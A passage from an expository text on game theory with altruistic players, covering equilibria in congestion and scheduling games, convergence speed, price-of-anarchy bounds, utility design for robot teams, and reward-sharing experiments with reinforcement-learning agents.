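Jobs 5.9 and 6 are now on A, and jobs 1 and 4 are on B. This is the starting arrangement with the machines swapped, so the same moves can repeat forever. After step 2 the total is 21.9 minutes, the lowest possible, but the owner of job 5.9 can still gain by moving. Pairing job 1 with job 5.9 and job 4 with job 6 gives the same total and is stable. The owners would have reached this arrangement if the altruist had moved immediately after step 1.

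On identical machines, Shortest-First has an equilibrium for any mixture of altruism levels. Selfish owners have an equilibrium that also minimizes the total finishing time. In that equilibrium, no owner can reduce their own finishing time or the total by moving, so no owner can reduce a weighted average of the two.

The same four jobs can also cycle if all the owners have α = 0.5. In step 3, the owner of job 5.9 gains 3 minutes and delays job 6 by 5.9, which counts as only 2.95. Hoefer and Skopalik found job lengths that allow a cycle for every shared α strictly between 0 and 1, although selfish owners and full altruists always settle. Equal altruism does not guarantee settling here because selfish owners under Shortest-First have no exact potential to combine with the social cost. The function that guarantees they settle is lexicographic. It ranks outcomes somewhat as a dictionary ranks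 words, and does not measure how much an owner gains by moving.

Longest-First, which runs longer jobs before shorter ones, can leave no equilibrium. Suppose an altruist has an 11-minute job and selfish owners have jobs of 10, 7, 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1 minutes, to be run on two machines. The owner of the 10-minute job chooses the machine without the altruist's job, the owner of the 7-minute job joins the 10-minute job, and the owners of the three short jobs choose the altruist's machine. The altruist's job now delays three others, so the altruist moves it to the other machine, where it delays only two. The owner of the 10-minute job then switches machines to avoid it again.

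Time-Sharing avoids these problems. Each machine divides its capacity equally among its unfinished jobs. Jobs of 1, 2 and 3 minutes on one machine finish after 3, 5 and 6 minutes, compared with 1, 3 and 6 under Shortest-First. Two jobs on the same machine delay each other equally, by the length of the shorter one, so the argument for linear delays applies, with hᵢ as the job's own length. Every sequence of improving moves therefore ends, even if a job's length varies arbitrarily from one machine to another.

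| How each machine runs its jobs | Does every mixture of altruism levels have an equilibrium? | Do improving moves always end? |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs finish together | no | no |
| Longest-First | no | no |
| Shortest-First | yes | no |
| Time-Sharing | yes | yes |

The table is for identical machines. The case where all jobs finish together is the same as the game with convoys, with job lengths in place of numbers of lorries.

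An equilibrium under Time-Sharing is also easy to compute, because P equals the total finishing time of the same arrangement under Shortest-First minus, for each job i, αᵢ/(1 + αᵢ) times its length. Under Shortest-First, a job that is k-th from last on its machine adds k times its length to the total, since it delays itself and the k − 1 jobs after it. A standard matching algorithm can therefore assign jobs to positions so as to minimize P, and the resulting arrangement is an equilibrium.

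### Continuous traffic

Chen and Kempe (2008), in *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing*, proved that continuous traffic always has an equilibrium for every mixture of altruism levels, even if there are infinitely many. Continuous traffic can divide in any proportion, so it avoids the jumps in delay that kept Mia and Olga moving. For example, when traffic splits evenly between two identical roads, both roads look equally slow to every driver, whatever their α.

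A game can have a pure equilibrium without having a potential. *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players* (2026) studies continuous games in which players add different amounts to congestion, such as drivers of electric cars who need different amounts of charge. These games generally have no potential, but the paper proves that they still have pure equilibria. The proof adds random shocks to the players' costs and lets the shocks shrink to zero.

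Drivers may not reach an equilibrium even if one exists. With linear delays, however, there is again a potential function for any mixture of altruism levels. A driver with level α perceives road e as taking (1 + α)aₑf + bₑ when it carries traffic f. Dividing by 1 + α gives aₑf + bₑ/(1 + α), so drivers disagree only about the fixed part, and the potential falls as traffic shifts to routes with lower perceived delays.

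## How fast do altruistic players settle, and how good is play before then?

A potential function guarantees that players eventually settle, but the number of moves they need can grow exponentially with the size of the game, even when delays are linear.

### Why settling can take so long

Suppose thirty neighbours each set their wireless router to one of two channels. Any two routers on the same channel delay each other by the same number of milliseconds, which depends on the pair. Each owner switches channel whenever this would reduce their own delay. This is one of the two-strategy network games that are equivalent to congestion games with linear delays. Hoefer and Skopalik show that the owners' moves are the steps of a well-known algorithm for MaxCut, the problem of splitting the points of a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have the largest possible total weight.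 The algorithm moves one point at a time for as long as the total improves, and on some networks it can take exponentially many steps.

Altruism does not shorten these sequences. If a switch saves an owner 5 milliseconds, it also saves the other owners a total of 5 milliseconds, because any two routers delay each other equally. An owner with altruism level α counts the saving as 5(1 + α), which is positive at every α, so altruistic and selfish owners make the same moves.

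Other ways of finding an equilibrium may also be slow. The problem is PLS-complete, so a fast method for it would also find local optima quickly in a large class of other optimisation problems, and nobody knows such a method.

If all the delays are whole numbers of milliseconds, though, a sequence of moves can be exponentially long only if some delays are exponentially large. Each move lowers the total delay, summed over all pairs of routers that share a channel, by at least 1 millisecond. Thirty routers make 435 pairs, so if no pair's delay exceeds 10 milliseconds, the total is at most 4,350 milliseconds and the owners settle within 4,350 moves.

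### Games that settle quickly

Jobs on machines settle much faster. Ackermann and Röglin describe an argument by Ieong and colleagues for selfish owners. An owner choosing a machine only compares delays, so only their order matters. With n jobs and m machines there are nm possible delays, and one can replace each with its rank from shortest to longest. Rosenthal's potential, computed from these ranks, is at most n²m, and every improving move lowers it by at least 1. Ten jobs on five machines therefore settle within 500 moves, in whatever order the owners move.

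The same bound holds for altruists with the same α, because they all perceive the same delays and one list is enough. If their values of α differ, one owner may perceive machine A as slower than machine B while another perceives the reverse, so no single list works for all owners.

Selfish players also settle quickly in matroid games, where players can swap resources one at a time. Hoefer and Skopalik leave open whether matroid games with altruists settle as quickly. They do if delays are convex and all players share the same α, since the players again face common perceived delays, so the open question concerns mixed groups. If delays are convex, a planner can compute an equilibrium for a mixed group in a reasonable time, but the players' own moves might take much longer to reach one.

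### Moving in random order

Mixed groups with convex delays can cycle, as Quinn, Rosa and Sam did, but they eventually settle if the players move in random order. Ackermann and Röglin studied how long this takes when players perceive different delays and each can use only two machines. Their results apply to altruists if the actual delays are convex and strictly rising and no player is ever indifferent between two machines.

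Each machine can be drawn as a point and each player as a line between the two machines it can use. If the lines connect all n machines without forming a closed loop, the players settle within 2n² moves, whatever order they move in. This is because such a game can be built by adding players one at a time, each with one new machine, and the new machine can always be given a delay that reproduces the new player's preferences without changing anyone else's. The result is an ordinary game with common delays, so the argument about positions applies.

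If the lines form a circle, the players can cycle. Quinn, Rosa and Sam's game is a small example. Adding more machines like C, each with another selfish player, can enlarge it to 20 machines and 20 players, with Sam still the only altruist. Everyone is content if they all use the machine clockwise from them, or if they all use the other one. If an unbroken stretch of k players uses the clockwise machine and the rest do not, exactly two players want to move. One move would lengthen the stretch by one player and the other would shorten it by one. When a coin toss decides who moves, k rises or falls by one at random until it reaches 0 or 20. From a starting length of k, this takes k(20 − k) moves on average, which is at most 100. Ackermann and Röglin proved that the average grows no faster than n² on any circle.

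One conjecture is that the average number of moves can grow faster than any polynomial when players have more machines to choose from. Simulations of one family of games support this, but it was proposed without a proof. The conjecture also covers players whose preferences differ in arbitrary ways. Altruists differ only in how much weight they give to the same actual delays, so they might settle quickly even if the conjecture is true.

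### Learning without settling

Players who never settle can still do reasonably well on average. Suppose they play the same game every day and learn from experience. A player's regret is its average perceived cost so far minus the average it would have had if it had played the best single strategy every day, given what the others did.

If the three drivers from the first example all use the main road every morning, a selfish driver has no regret, since the bypass would have taken 32 minutes instead of 30. A driver with α = 0.5 counts their own 30 minutes plus half of the other two drivers' combined 60, for a total of 60. On the bypass, the total would have been 32 plus half of 40, or 52, so the driver's regret is 8 minutes a day.

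Some learning methods make a player's regret shrink towards zero whatever the other players do. Chen and colleagues proved that if every player uses such a method, the long-run average social cost stays within the smoothness bound, even if the players are altruistic and play never converges. For atomic games with linear delays and a shared α, this average is at most (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) times the optimum, which is the same bound as for equilibria.

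The proof averages the smoothness argument over all the days. This works because players without regret would not have gained, on average, by using their strategy in the optimum every day. By the same calculation, if the players are still learning and each of the n players has a regret of r, the upper bound on the average social cost rises by 3nr/(2 + α).

An altruist needs more information than a selfish player to learn like this. A selfish driver only has to know how long each route would have taken, but an altruist also has to know how much taking it would have delayed the other drivers.

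The better guarantees for pure equilibria on machines don't hold for learning. Full altruists who keep choosing among identical machines at random have no regret, but their average social cost can be nearly twice the optimum, as in the earlier example.

In valid utility games, learning players get at least half the best possible welfare. Blum and colleagues showed in 2008 that this remains true for selfish players even if others join the game and behave arbitrarily. Chen and colleagues' result implies that the guarantee would be no better if the newcomers were altruists.

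### One move each

Sometimes each player has to choose once and keep to that choice, so players can't wait for an equilibrium or learn from repeated play. *The Impact of Selfish Behavior in Load Balancing Games* (Bilò and Vinci, 2022) compares two kinds of player who join an empty game one after another. A selfish player minimises its own cost at the moment it joins. A cooperative player minimises the increase in social cost, so it behaves like a full altruist towards the players already there.

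A cooperative player may harm later players by sparing earlier ones. Suppose machine A takes 4 minutes per job and machine B takes 10, so two jobs sharing B take 20 minutes each. Xavier arrives first and can use only A, Yara arrives second and can use either machine, and Zoe arrives last and can use only B.

If Yara is selfish, she joins Xavier on A, where her job takes 8 minutes instead of 10. Zoe then has B to herself, and the total is 8 + 8 + 10 = 26 minutes. If Yara is cooperative, she chooses B, because this adds 10 minutes to the total so far, while joining Xavier would add 12. Zoe then has to share B with her, and the total is 4 + 20 + 20 = 44 minutes. Yara would now prefer to move to A, but she can no longer switch.

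| Highest ratio to the optimum, linear delays | Selfish players | Full altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Pure equilibrium | 2.5 | 3 |
| One move each | 2 + √5, about 4.24 | 17/3, about 5.67 |
| One move each, players of different sizes | 4 + 2√3, about 7.46 | 3 + 2√2, about 5.83 |

When all players are the same size, altruists have a worse guarantee than selfish players both at equilibrium and after one move each, but when sizes differ, altruists have the better guarantee after one move each. Bilò and Vinci proved that the guarantees for selfish players after one move each are exact even if every player uses only one machine.

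The figure of 17/3 is also the price of anarchy for players who care only about their friends, and the two proofs share an inequality. If a resource's delay equals its number of users, a cooperative player who joins x others raises the social cost by (x + 1)² − x² = 2x + 1. Each player picks the strategy with the smallest increase, so that increase is at most what the player's strategy in the optimum would have caused. The increases add up to the final social cost, and loads only grow as players arrive. A resource with x users at the end and y in the optimum therefore contributes at most y(2x + 1) to the upper bound on the final cost, as in Rahn and Schäfer's proof for friends.

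On identical machines with linear delays and jobs of equal size, the least busy machine is best for both kinds of player, so they make the same choices. The highest ratio in this case is between 4 and 4.06.

### When more rounds do not help

In congestion games, altruists have a much weaker guarantee after one move each than at equilibrium. In some games where agents create value together, the two guarantees are the same. Konda, Chandan and colleagues (2024), in *Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games*, study agents who choose among resources such as sites to guard. Each further agent at a site adds value, but no more than the one before. Curvature, written C, measures how far the added value eventually falls:

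C = 1 − (value added by one more agent when very many are already there) / (value added by the first).

If every agent adds the same amount, C is 0. If one guard is enough to protect a site and any others are useless, C is 1.

The agents start with no sites and take turns choosing their best response. A round ends when each has had one turn. If they all maximise total welfare, as full altruists do, they reach at least 1/(1 + C) of the best possible welfare after one round, which is two thirds for C = 0.5 and half for C = 1. The guarantee is the same after any further rounds and at equilibrium.

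Altruistic players can get stuck below the best total after one round. For example, two guards choose among three sites worth 10, 11 and 1, each of which needs only one guard. The first guard can protect the site worth 10 or the one worth 11, and the second can protect the one worth 11 or the one worth 1. If they choose in turn to maximise the total, the first takes the site worth 11 and the second takes the one worth 1, for a total of 12. The best total is 21, with the first guard at the site worth 10 and the second at the one worth 11, but if either guard moved alone, the total would fall to 11.

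Suppose a designer instead gives each guard the full value of a site if they are alone there, and half of it if another guard is already there. The first guard again takes the site worth 11. The second joins, because half of 11 is more than 1, so the total after one round is only 11. In the second round the first guard moves, because moving gives 10 and staying gives 5.5, and the total rises to 21. This objective produces a lower total than common interest after one round, but a much higher one after two.

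Konda and colleagues worked out how far objectives of this type can improve on common interest. The best objective for a single round guarantees 1 − C/2, and no objective guarantees more after any fixed number of rounds. The best objective for the long run guarantees 1 − C/e at equilibrium (e ≈ 2.718) but does worse at the start.

| Guaranteed share of the best welfare | C = 0.5 | C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
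| Common interest, after one round and at equilibrium | 67% | 50% |
| Best objective for one round, after one round and at equilibrium | 75% | 50% |
| Best objective for the long run, after one round | at most 73% | 0% |
| Best objective for the long run, at equilibrium | 82% | 63% |

The zero arises because the long-run objective rewards agents for crowding together. When one guard is enough to protect a site, the second guard there still receives credit for 42 per cent of the site's value, the third for 25 per cent and the fourth for 18 per cent. In one round, a long line of guards may therefore all join the same valuable site, because each finds that the best empty site is worth slightly less than the credit for joining. The credits shrink so slowly that the total value of the sites left empty has no upper limit as the number of guards grows.

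Accepting a slightly lower guarantee at equilibrium avoids most of this damage. For the case where one guard is enough, Konda and colleagues derived the exact trade-off between the guarantees at equilibrium and after one round. An objective that guarantees 62.5 per cent at equilibrium, instead of the maximum of 63.2, can guarantee 38 per cent after one round. Lowering the equilibrium guarantee to 60 per cent raises the one-round guarantee to 43 per cent.

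These are worst cases, and the differences are much smaller in typical games. Konda and colleagues simulated 100 random problems in which 20 agents defended 30 targets of random value. Each agent chose between two pairs of neighbouring targets and had a 50 per cent chance of defending each target in its chosen pair. After one round, the objective designed for one round did best in the worst of the 100 problems. Average results differed little between the objectives, and welfare hardly changed after the second round.

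### Inspecting boats in Minnesota

Boats carry invasive species such as zebra mussels from lake to lake. In Minnesota, 84 counties each decide separately where to inspect boats. Lee, Hildebrand and colleagues (2026) modelled these decisions in *Random-Restart Best-Response Dynamics for Large-Scale Integer Programming Games and Their Applications*. They used estimates of boat traffic between 9,182 lakes, infestation records for four species, and 436 inspection stations divided among the counties in proportion to their funding. A boat can be inspected if there is a station at either end of its trip. Social welfare is the number of risky trips inspected, with each trip counted once for every species it might spread.

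A selfish county in this model cares only about risky trips into its own lakes. It would rather inspect a lake that receives 40 such trips than one that sends 100 to other counties. A locally altruistic county also counts the trips that leave its lakes. It has no influence on any other trips, so it makes the same choices as a full altruist.

Selfish counties may have no pure equilibrium, so Lee and colleagues used best responses with random restarts. In each round, the counties take turns in random order and switch to their best placement of stations. If no county changes its placement in a round, they are at an equilibrium. If they have not reached one after 20 rounds, the process restarts from a random placement. In tests on made-up networks with 2 to 30 counties, selfish counties reached an equilibrium in about two rounds on average with one species. With several species they usually needed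 four or more, and in 4 of the 27 test cases Lee and colleagues found no equilibrium.

| Minnesota, 84 counties | Rounds | Risky trips inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, starting with no stations | 5 | 758,800 |
| Selfish, starting from a central plan | 7 | 761,400 |
| Best central plan found in an hour | – | 887,700 |

Under the central plan, counties would inspect about 17 per cent more risky trips than in the better of the two selfish equilibria. Other selfish equilibria might be better, but Lee and colleagues' calculations show that none can exceed 861,700, so selfish counties must fall at least 3 per cent short of the plan. Most counties would be better off under the plan by their own selfish measure, although a few, such as Sibley and Winona, would lose.

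Lee and colleagues proved that the best plan is an equilibrium for locally altruistic counties, because total welfare is a potential function for their game. They did not simulate best responses for these counties, so the comparison is between equilibria that selfish counties reached and the best equilibrium available to altruistic ones. Altruistic counties that started from the central plan could only improve it, but from another starting point they might stop at a worse plan. The game is a covering problem with C = 1, so Konda and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that altruistic counties starting with no stations will reach at least half of the best total after one round. The selfish counties reached about 86 per cent of the central plan's total.

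## Which objective should a designer give each agent?

Minnesota's counties have interests of their own, but an engineer who builds a team of robots can choose what each robot maximises. A road authority can similarly influence drivers' objectives by changing what they pay.

### Tolls as induced altruism

Pigou's toll gives selfish drivers the incentives of full altruists by charging them for the delay they cause others. When all three drivers use the main road, the toll is equivalent to 20 minutes. Travel time plus toll is 30 + 20 = 50 minutes, so one driver switches to the bypass, which takes 32. With two cars left, the toll falls to 10 minutes and the total to 20 + 10 = 30, so both drivers stay.

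The toll therefore has the faults of altruism as well as its benefits. In the game with three players and six resources, with delays fixed at their α = 1 values, it can leave selfish players stuck at a total of 27, whereas they would settle at 9 without it. Across all atomic games with linear delays, the toll raises the price of anarchy from 2.5 to 3. According to Ferguson and colleagues, even the best objective for players who choose one at a time lowers the price of anarchy only to about 2.012, so no toll can remove the part of the loss that comes from choosing separately.

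Chen and colleagues note that drivers may value time differently. If the authority charges 1 euro per minute of delay, a driver who values a minute at 2 euros treats a 20-euro toll as 10 minutes of delay and behaves as if α were 1/2. The same toll can therefore make drivers with different incomes act as if they had different values of α, and such a mixed population may have no equilibrium when delays are not linear.

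### Four objectives for three robots

Three robots, A, B and C, each watch one area. Any of them can watch the harbour, which is worth 28. A can instead watch the station (24), B the market (13) and C the park (6). A second robot in the same area adds no value. The best arrangement puts C at the harbour, A at the station and B at the market, for a total of 65.

The designer considers four objectives:

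- **Team objective:** each robot maximises the total value of all watched areas.
- **Marginal contribution:** each robot maximises the total minus what the total would be without that robot.
- **Equal share:** robots in the same area split its value equally.
- **Optimised rule:** a robot alone in an area gets its full value, two robots there get 3/7 of it each, and three get 2/7 each. No other way of rewarding three robots by the number in their area has a better worst case.

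| Objective | Reward for each of two robots at the harbour | Total value at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Team objective | the team's total | 47, 58 or 65 |
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 47, 58 or 65 |
| Equal share | 14 | 52 |
| Optimised rule | 12 | 65 |

Under the team objective, A can get stuck at the harbour, because moving to the station would lower the total by 4, and if B or C joined A, their own areas would go unwatched. Under equal share, C gains by joining A at the harbour, and A then prefers the station to half of the harbour's 28. But equal share also draws B away from the market, because B would get 14 at the harbour and only 13 at the market. The optimised rule gives a second agent at the harbour just enough to attract C but not enough to attract B.

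### Why two of the objectives are equivalent

Let W be the total value, aᵢ robot i's choice and a₋ᵢ everyone else's choices. Robot i's marginal contribution is

W(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − W(∅, a₋ᵢ),

where ∅ means that robot i does nothing. As with Gus's payment for his presence, the amount subtracted doesn't depend on robot i's own choice, so any switch changes its marginal contribution and the team's total equally. The two objectives therefore have the same best responses, the same equilibria and the same guarantees.

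In this example, a robot can calculate its marginal contribution from what its own area is worth and whether another robot is there, whereas calculating the team's total requires knowing about every watched area. The marginal contribution also gives a robot that learns from rewards a clearer signal, because choices made in other areas don't affect its reward.

### Guarantees for covering games

The robots play a covering game, in which an area counts in full if at least one robot is there. Since the robots seek value, the guarantees below are shares of the best possible total, and higher is better.

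Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, give an exact formula for any rule that pays each of j robots in an area a fraction f(j) of its value, where f(1) = 1 and f never rises with j. If at most k robots can be in one area, the worst equilibrium is worth at least 1/(1 + χ) of the optimum. Here χ is the largest of the numbers

j·f(j) − f(j + 1) for j from 1 to k − 1, and (k − 1)·f(k).

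The proof compares an equilibrium with the best arrangement. No robot gains by switching to its place in the best arrangement, so the robots' rewards add up to at least the total they would get if each switched while the others stayed put. A robot that switched to an unwatched area worth v would get all of v. At an area worth v with j robots, those robots get j·f(j)·v in total, and a newcomer would get f(j + 1)·v. If all k robots are already there, the one that belongs there in the best arrangement keeps its f(k)·v. The areas that the best arrangement adds are therefore worth at most χ times as much as the areas the robots already watch, and the best total is at most 1 + χ times the equilibrium total. Areas that the best arrangement abandons don't weaken this bound, because they add nothing to the best total.

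If the reward falls too sharply when a second robot arrives, 1 − f(2) is large and no other robot dislodges a badly placed one, whereas a reward that falls too slowly makes (k − 1)·f(k) large and lets robots crowd together. With three robots, the optimised rule makes all the numbers in the formula equal to 4/7, which gives a guarantee of 7/11. Martin Gairing derived this rule for teams of any size in 2009. As teams grow, its guarantee falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, and its rewards approach those of the long-run objective for guards described earlier.

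| Guaranteed share of the best total | Worst equilibrium, three robots | Best equilibrium, three robots | Worst equilibrium, very large teams | Best equilibrium, very large teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team objective or marginal contribution | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Equal share | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Equal share with the best α | 64% | 64% | 60% | 60% |
| Optimised rule | 64% | 64% | 63% | 63% |

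In the row with α, altruism is a setting the designer can adjust. Each robot's own payoff is an equal share, and it gives weight α to the other robots' payoffs. It then values an area as if two robots there got (1 − α)/2 each and three got (1 − α)/3 each. At α = 1/7 these fractions are 3/7 and 2/7, so the optimised rule for three robots is equal share with a little altruism. In very large teams the best setting is α = 1/3, which guarantees 60 per cent, while selfish robots and full altruists both guarantee only 50. This is compatible with the constant price of anarchy of 2 in valid utility games, because that figure is for the worst game in a wider class.

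### Diminishing and increasing returns

In many problems, a second agent at the same resource adds some value, but less than the first. In *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, Paccagnan and Marden (2018) found the best rule for such problems by solving a linear program. They tested it on 100,000 random problems with ten vehicles and eleven targets. Each vehicle could choose between two of the targets and had an 80 per cent chance of success, so sending a second vehicle to a target raised the chance of success there from 80 to 96 per cent.

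| Objective | Guaranteed share of the optimum | Lowest share in the random problems |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 55.6% | 71.5% |
| Equal share | 56.8% | 74.4% |
| Optimised rule | 68.8% | 80.2% |

Although the optimised rule is designed for the worst case, it also beat equal share on average in a second simulation, where 100 network stations chose which data to store.

When agents accomplish more together than separately, equal share is the better choice. Suppose two robots can each clear rubble at a north or south site. In the north, one robot clears 1 tonne an hour and two together clear 4. In the south, one clears 3 and two clear 12. If both start in the north and one moves south, the total stays at 1 + 3 = 4, so robots with the team objective have no reason to move. Under equal share, each robot gets 2 in the north but would get 3 by moving south alone. One therefore moves,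 the other follows, and together they clear 12 tonnes an hour.

Paccagnan and Marden proved that no rule of this kind beats equal share when returns increase. Equal share's guarantee is n/w(n), where w(n) is the ratio of what n agents achieve together to what one achieves alone. If w(n) = n², the guarantee for ten agents is 10 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for the team objective. Both figures are low because ten robots may each be working alone while a site that needs all ten stands empty. The first to arrive would still be alone, so no reward based on the number of robots present can make it worth going first.

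### Adding up different people's payoffs

All these percentages rely on a total. A designer can define one for robots, but agents that act for different people may have payoffs in units that nobody can compare. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, warn that the best design can then depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 1. The equilibrium total is 4, and the best total is 6, from mutual cooperation. Tripling all the first player's payoffs leaves selfish choices unchanged, but the equilibrium total becomes 8 and the best total becomes 13, which requires the first player to defect while the second cooperates. Shilov and colleagues propose multiplying the players' payoffs instead of adding them,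 so that the scale cancels out of the ratio between the best and equilibrium outcomes.

### When the best rule makes the optimum unstable

If the market is worth 11 instead of 13, the best arrangement is the same as before, with a total of 63. But under the optimised rule, B can now get 12 by joining C at the harbour. In the only equilibrium, B and C are both at the harbour and no one watches the market, for a total of 52. Under the team objective, the best arrangement is an equilibrium, but so are arrangements with totals of 58 and 45.

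Ramaswamy and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable for rules based only on an area's value and the number of robots there. To guarantee more than half of the optimum, χ must be below 1, so f(2) must be above zero. But suppose one robot can only watch an area worth 1, while another can watch either that area or one worth slightly less than f(2). The second robot joins the first, and the total is 1 instead of almost 1 + f(2). A guarantee of 60 per cent requires f(2) to be at least 1/3, so in some games even the best equilibrium reaches only about 75 per cent of the optimum. At the highest possible guarantee, 1 − 1/e, the best equilibrium is also guaranteed to reach only 1 − 1/e of the optimum.

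Giving the robots more information removes the conflict. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' solution, a robot finds the most valuable area it could watch that no other robot is watching. It compares this with the most valuable unwatched area open to the robots it might displace, including any that those robots might displace in turn. If the displaced robots could reach a more valuable area, the first robot follows the optimised rule. Otherwise it follows its marginal contribution.

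When the market is worth 11 and C is at the harbour, B stays at the market because moving to the harbour could only push C back to the park, which is worth 6. If A is at the harbour instead, C joins A because that could push A to the station, which is worth 24, and A then leaves. This method guarantees at least 1 − 1/e of the optimal value at the worst equilibrium, and an optimal allocation is always an equilibrium.

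### Agents that see only some of the others

These rules assume that a robot can count the others in its area. Singh and Brown (2026) show in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* that in covering games, if even one agent cannot observe one other agent, no rule guarantees more than half of the optimum, however large the team.

An example with two robots shows why. One can watch only the harbour, worth 28. The other cannot see the first, and can watch either the harbour or a warehouse worth 27. Whatever fraction of an area's value the designer gives a robot for being alone there, both areas look empty to the second robot, so it picks the harbour. The robots then cover a total value of 28 instead of 55.

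The guarantee falls further as more agents become unable to see the others. Suppose b agents in a team of n can see nobody, and the rest see everyone except any agents hidden from them. No rule can then guarantee more than 1/(1 + b) or 1/n, whichever is larger. With three such agents in a team of ten, the limit is 25 per cent. Marginal contribution reaches this limit if the other agents can see at least one of the b agents. If all b are also hidden, marginal contribution guarantees 1/(2 + b) or 1/n, whichever is larger, and a better rule may exist.

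The pattern of missing links matters as well as their number. If at least one agent in every pair can see the other, marginal contribution still guarantees half. For example, if the robots are numbered and each sees only those before it, almost half of the possible observations are missing, but the guarantee is the same as with a single missing link.

When returns increase, missing information doesn't lower the best guarantee. Singh and Brown proved that agents who ignore each other completely still achieve n/w(n), the best possible guarantee on any network. The two robots clearing rubble would both go to the south site, because it is worth 3 and the other site is worth 1.

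Some combinations of rule and network produce games with no pure equilibrium, and the guarantees don't apply to those games. This doesn't affect the results for agents who see nobody, because games on those networks always have a pure equilibrium.

### Moving in groups

A designer can let robots change places together instead of changing the reward. With the market worth 13 again, if A is at the harbour and C is in the park, no robot can raise the total of 47 by moving alone. But A and C can agree that C will take the harbour and A the station, which raises the total to 65.

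*Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) defines a k-strong equilibrium as an outcome in which no group of up to k agents can raise the team's total by changing their actions together. When all agents share a common objective, the optimum is always a k-strong equilibrium. If k = 1, a k-strong equilibrium is an ordinary equilibrium, and if k equals the number of agents, n, it must be optimal.

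For covering games, Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a linear program for the exact guarantee. Its solution is

(n − 1)/(2n − k − 1).

To see why, suppose a random group of k robots switches to its part in the best arrangement. An area that only the best arrangement covers gains a robot with probability at least k/n. An area that only the present arrangement covers loses its robot with probability at most k/n. An area that both cover goes unwatched only if its present robot is in the group and the robot due to replace it is not, which happens with probability at most k(n − k)/(n(n − 1)). No group of k robots can raise the total by switching, so the expected losses are at least as large as the expected gains. The best total therefore exceeds the present one by at most (n − k)/(n − 1) of the present total.

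| Largest group, team of 20 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed share of the best total | 50% | 51% | 56% | 66% | 79% | 100% |

Letting robots move in small groups barely improves the guarantee in a large team. With 20 robots, groups would need nine members to match what the optimised rule guarantees when robots move alone. Unlike the optimised rule, though, the team objective keeps the optimum stable at every group size. In congestion games, Ferguson and colleagues found that joint moves also reduce the price of anarchy for full altruists, which is 3 when players move alone.

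Joint moves are less reliable when agents have separate payoffs and each joins a move only if it gains. In *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics*, Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2013) studied games in which every player's payoff is at least its marginal contribution to welfare and taking part never lowers welfare. With n players, an ordinary equilibrium in these games can be worth as little as 1/n of the optimum, but an outcome that no group would leave is worth at least half the optimum. Such an outcome may not exist in these games, though it always does in a common-interest game.

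Larger groups also need much more communication and computation. In a team of 25 robots with ten options each, a full round of single moves requires 250 evaluations of the team's total. A round of pair moves requires 30,000, because there are 300 pairs with 100 joint options each, and a round for groups of five requires more than 5 billion. Ferguson and colleagues' upper bound on the evaluations needed to reach equilibrium is only about 50 per cent higher for groups of five than for single moves, but this is not reassuring, because the bound is already exponential in the number of robots.

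They also simulated random problems with 25 agents and 100 resources, in which a random group of fixed size moved at each step. Among group sizes up to five, larger groups did better both during the run and at the end. Smaller groups needed fewer evaluations to reach moderate totals, but larger groups reached the highest totals much more often.

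## What do experiments with AI agents show?

The guarantees for designed objectives assume that agents know the outcome of each choice and pick the best one. AI agents often lack this knowledge. Some learn by trial and error, and others are language models acting on written instructions. When a group of them does badly, it may be at a bad equilibrium, but the agents may also have failed to learn or to think ahead. If they have, more altruism might not help.

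### Apples and a dirty river

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards. Researchers study cooperation among such agents using sequential social dilemmas, which are games of many steps where each agent can gain by acting selfishly, but the group does better if everyone cooperates.

Clean Up is one of the most widely used games in experiments with AI agents. Several agents move around a grid that contains an orchard and a river, and each earns 1 point for every apple it eats. As waste builds up in the river, apples grow more slowly, and above a certain level of pollution they stop growing. Any agent can clean the river, but cleaning earns nothing and takes the agent away from the orchard. The incentives resemble those in Ledyard's envelope experiment, but cooperating takes a long series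 of movements that the agents first have to discover.

### How much reward do the agents have to share?

In a small game, one can calculate the self-interest level, the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while cooperation remains its best choice. Clean Up has far too many strategies for that. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the level by training agents in three stages:

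1. One agent trains alone, and others join one at a time until the group is complete. Each keeps all of its own reward.
2. The agents begin to exchange rewards. The share that each one keeps falls in steps, with 18 million more moves of training at every step.
3. The estimate is the largest share at which the group's total is not statistically worse than the best total at any share.

The agents first learn to be selfish, so that the test is hard. If they still end up cooperating, selfish behaviour is probably not stable at that level of sharing. Willis and colleagues ran the procedure five times for each game.

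In Commons Harvest, agents eat apples that grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch with no apples left never recovers. Groups of two to four selfish agents left enough apples to regrow, but groups of five to seven ate everything. When seven agents exchanged rewards, the group collected an average of 295 apples if each agent kept 33 per cent of its reward, and 540 if each kept 29 per cent. In Clean Up, also with seven agents, the total peaked at 4,613 when each kept 25 per cent. The estimated self-interest levels are therefore 0.29 to 0.33 for Commons Harvest and 0.25 to 0.29 for Clean Up.

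In a group of seven, keeping 29 per cent corresponds to α = 0.4 and keeping 25 per cent to α = 0.5.

Before the exchange, recordings from one run of Clean Up show three agents cleaning at the start, leaving for the orchard as soon as apples appeared, and going back to cleaning only when the apples ran out. After the exchange, one of the three cleaned full time. It ate no apples and earned only its share of what the others ate.

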